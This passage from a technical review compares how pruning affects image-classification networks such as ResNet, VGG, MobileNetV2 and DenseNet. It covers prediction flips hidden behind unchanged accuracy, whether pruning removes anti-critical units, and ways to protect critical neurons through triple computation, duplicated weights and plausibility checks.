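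Retraining can change how networks compare after pruning. In *Towards Adaptive Deep Learning* (2025), ResNet-20 had 71.3% accuracy after 50% pruning and 82.8% after it was rebuilt and retrained. VGG-16 had 88.1% right after pruning and 88.8% after retraining. ResNet-20 is far smaller than VGG-16, so the difference could come from its size as easily as from its shortcut connections.

*Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) ranks the families in the opposite order. ResNet50 lost a third of its weights and reached 73.0% accuracy, slightly more than before pruning, while VGG16 dropped substantially, to 61.6%. Single removals harmed VGG16 least in the 2021 comparison, so a network that tolerates losing one unit may not tolerate pruning. But the 2025 compression ratio counts weights, and most of VGG16's weights are outside its convolutional layers.

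In *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI*, Fernandez, Valdes and colleagues (2026) pruned whole structures from ResNet-152, EfficientNet-B2, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, all trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The compact networks lost the most accuracy at high pruning ratios.

Other comparisons treat the families differently. *PruneNAS* (2026) limits pruning in MobileNetV2 to 70% of any group of tied channels and spreads it over five rounds of retraining, but prunes ResNet-50 in a single round with no limit. *One-Cycle Structured Pruning via Stability-Driven Subnetwork Search* (Ghimire, Kil and colleagues, 2025) prunes during training, once the set of filters chosen for deletion stops changing from one epoch to the next. Its ResNet-50 reached 75.49% accuracy on ImageNet with 57% less computation, but its MobileNetV2 was trained with settings taken from another project.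 Treating MobileNetV2 more carefully makes sense if the aim is a good small network, but it hides how much more fragile the network would be under equal treatment.

### Changed predictions behind the same accuracy

Suppose a network classifies 760 of 1,000 images correctly. After pruning, 30 of those become wrong and 30 of the other 240 become right.

| | Right after pruning | Wrong after pruning |
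|---|---|---|
| Right before | 730 | 30 |
| Wrong before | 30 | 210 |

Pruning leaves accuracy at 76.0% but changes the predicted labels of at least 60 images, because the network now gets 30 images wrong that it used to get right, and 30 right that it used to get wrong. The number could be higher, because some of the 210 images it got wrong both times may have moved from one wrong class to another. If the 30 newly misclassified images were all street signs, the pruned network could be unsafe in a car despite its unchanged accuracy.

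*Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, recommends reporting the share of originally correct answers that stay correct after pruning. In the example, this is 730 out of 760, or 96.1%. *As easy as PIE* (2025), on pruned language models, describes a measure called *flips*, the number of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The example has 60 flips.

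Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, measured how pruning changes the labels ResNet-50 assigns to ImageNet images. They trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 at each pruning level, setting the smallest weights to zero during training. For each image, they checked whether the label chosen by most of the pruned networks differed from the label chosen by most of the unpruned ones.

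| Weights removed | Accuracy | Images with a different label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 5,136 |

At 30% pruning, accuracy fell by only 0.22 percentage points, but about 3.6% of the images got a different label. Pruning may not have caused most of those changes. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers, with nothing pruned, changed the labels of 2,019 images and left accuracy almost the same. A count near 2,000 could therefore be background variation, but the counts at 70% and 90% pruning are clearly higher.

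The changes were also uneven across classes. At 70% pruning, 372 of the 1,000 classes had shifted significantly in accuracy relative to the overall accuracy, compared with about 50 expected by chance. At 30% pruning, only 68 had.

The affected images were difficult even for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.8% of them correctly. People who examined a sample judged that 44% of the affected images required a choice between closely related classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Pruning seems mainly to change predictions that were already uncertain. Hooker and colleagues also found that pruned networks performed worse on blurred, noisy or foggy pictures, especially at high pruning levels. They pruned weights instead of units and tested only residual networks, so their results don't show which family changes most.

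Retraining alone can also change predictions. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), retraining a vision transformer without pruning it changed 6% to 10% of its predictions, depending on the training settings. A fair test of pruning therefore needs a second copy of the network that gets the same retraining but keeps all its units.

### Whether pruning removes anti-critical units

Removing an anti-critical unit raises the network's confidence in the correct class, so these units look like ideal candidates for pruning. Diviš and Hrúz suggested that units that are anti-critical across classes could be removed, and called for research into whether pruning already removes them.

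Ordinary pruning may miss anti-critical units, because it targets units that have little effect, while anti-critical units have a noticeable but unhelpful effect. The smallest filters tend to produce weak channels, so removing one should barely change the confidence in either direction. Batch normalization weakens this argument, because it can amplify a weak channel.

C-SWAP comes close to testing whether pruning removes anti-critical units, because the units it classes as detrimental resemble them. It found detrimental units in all four networks, from 7% of units in ResNet-50 to 23% in the vision transformer. But C-SWAP deletes these units by design, so its results don't show what other pruning methods remove.

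Bauvin and colleagues also tested a simpler version that ranks all units once and deletes the detrimental ones first. It scored 42.3 in ResNet-50, compared with 24.0 for deleting the smallest weights first. In MobileNetV2 the scores were 28.7 and 26.3. The two methods must delete units in quite different orders, at least in ResNet-50. But the scores cover the whole pruning curve, so we can't tell from them how many detrimental units the size-based method deletes early.

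A detrimental unit isn't always anti-critical, either, because C-SWAP averages relative changes. Suppose removing a unit raises the correct class's score from 0.01 to 0.03 on one picture and lowers it from 0.90 to 0.45 on another, without changing either predicted class. The relative changes of +200% and −50% average +75%, so the unit would count as detrimental if the effect were significant. The absolute changes average −0.215, so the unit would be critical by the 2021 measure if the intact network was right on both pictures.

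A direct test would need little computation, because Diviš and Hrúz published their criticality statistics and the filter weights come with the Keras networks. One could take the 30% of units with the smallest weights in each layer and count how many of the anti-critical units are among them. About 30% would be among them by chance, so only a clearly higher share would mean that pruning removes anti-critical units more often than other units.

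### Computing critical neurons three times

*Selective Hardening of Critical Neurons in Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2022) protects the most critical neurons by computing each one's output three times, each time with a separate copy of the weights, and using the majority result. A fault in one copy therefore doesn't change the output. If all three results differ, the method sets the neuron to zero to keep an extreme value from spreading. To offset the extra computation and memory, it also deletes an equal number of the least critical neurons.

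Ruospo and colleagues rank neurons by the average size of their output, both for each class and overall, without removing them first. They treat each position in a channel as a separate neuron, so a single channel contains many neurons. They tested two ResNets and two DenseNets that classified CIFAR-10 images. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the channels of all earlier layers in its block.

| Network | Weights (thousands) | Extra memory, 1% protected | Extra memory, 5% protected | Change in computation, 5% protected |
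|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 270 | 7.67% | 22.56% | +0.12% |
| ResNet-32 | 464 | 1.66% | 15.45% | −0.08% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6,956 | 0.03% | 0.04% | −0.87% |
| DenseNet-161 | 26,483 | 0.01% | 0.01% | −0.76% |

Computation can fall because early neurons need few multiplications. A neuron that applies a 3×3 filter to three colour channels takes 27 multiplications, while one that applies it to 2,064 channels takes 18,576. In DenseNet-161, the protected neurons were all in the first layer, and most of the deleted ones were much deeper. The DenseNets also have far more weights than the ResNets, so their low memory overhead may be due more to their size than to the way they connect layers.

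When Ruospo and colleagues set the most critical neurons to zero, accuracy collapsed in the unprotected networks. With 5% of its neurons protected, DenseNet-161 stayed above 80% accuracy until 8% had failed, starting with the most critical. The vote that protects these neurons almost guarantees stability up to 5%. The slow decline after that point is more informative because it suggests that the next most critical neurons matter less.

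Voting works only if the copies fail independently. Ruospo and colleagues point out that one faulty processing element can corrupt many neurons. If all three copies run on that element, they may fail together. The voter can also fail. Voting also doesn't help when the hardware works but the network has learned the wrong thing.

### Guarding a few narrow layers

MobileNetV2 is fragile because its critical units are concentrated, but this also makes it easier to protect. Its first three projection layers contain 15 of its 20 most critical units, yet have only 64 channels (16 + 24 + 24), or 0.4% of all its units. In VGG16, the 20 most critical units are spread over nine layers with 2,624 units in total. Diviš and Hrúz similarly argue that a safety check on the network's behaviour could cover just the small area where the critical units are.

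In MobileNetV2, the three layers take about 24 million multiply-adds for a 224×224-pixel image. Computing them twice more would add 49 million, or about 16% of the network's 300 million. This overhead is much larger than in the DenseNets because a protected channel needs three computations at every pixel. But the layers have only 6,272 convolution weights, so storing two extra copies takes very little memory.

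Diviš and Hrúz propose storing the weights and biases of critical neurons in two places in memory and comparing them. For the 64 channels, this means 6,272 extra weights, about 25 kilobytes at 32 bits each, plus the batch normalization parameters. A comparison can detect the sign flips that ruined MobileNetV2 in the experiments by Galil and colleagues, but it doesn't show which copy is correct, so the system would need a third copy or a clean backup to reload. Those attacks searched the first ten layers, not just the projection layers. Duplicating all ten would add only about 18,000 weights, or 0.5% of the network, although an attacker could then target later layers.

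A plausibility check tests a unit's output instead of its weights. For example, engineers could record the normal range of each of the 64 channels and raise an alarm when a channel's value falls outside its range. This would catch a very large value but could miss a dead channel, because zero is often a normal output for a projection layer. A dead channel has the same value at every pixel, so the check should also test whether each channel's values vary across the image.

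Diviš and Hrúz also suggest retraining the network with chosen units switched off and adding a penalty for criticality, so that the network depends less on those units. They did not test any of these protections. Retraining could make the 64 channels less critical, but it might shift the dependence to other units, so the single-removal test would have to be repeated on the whole network.
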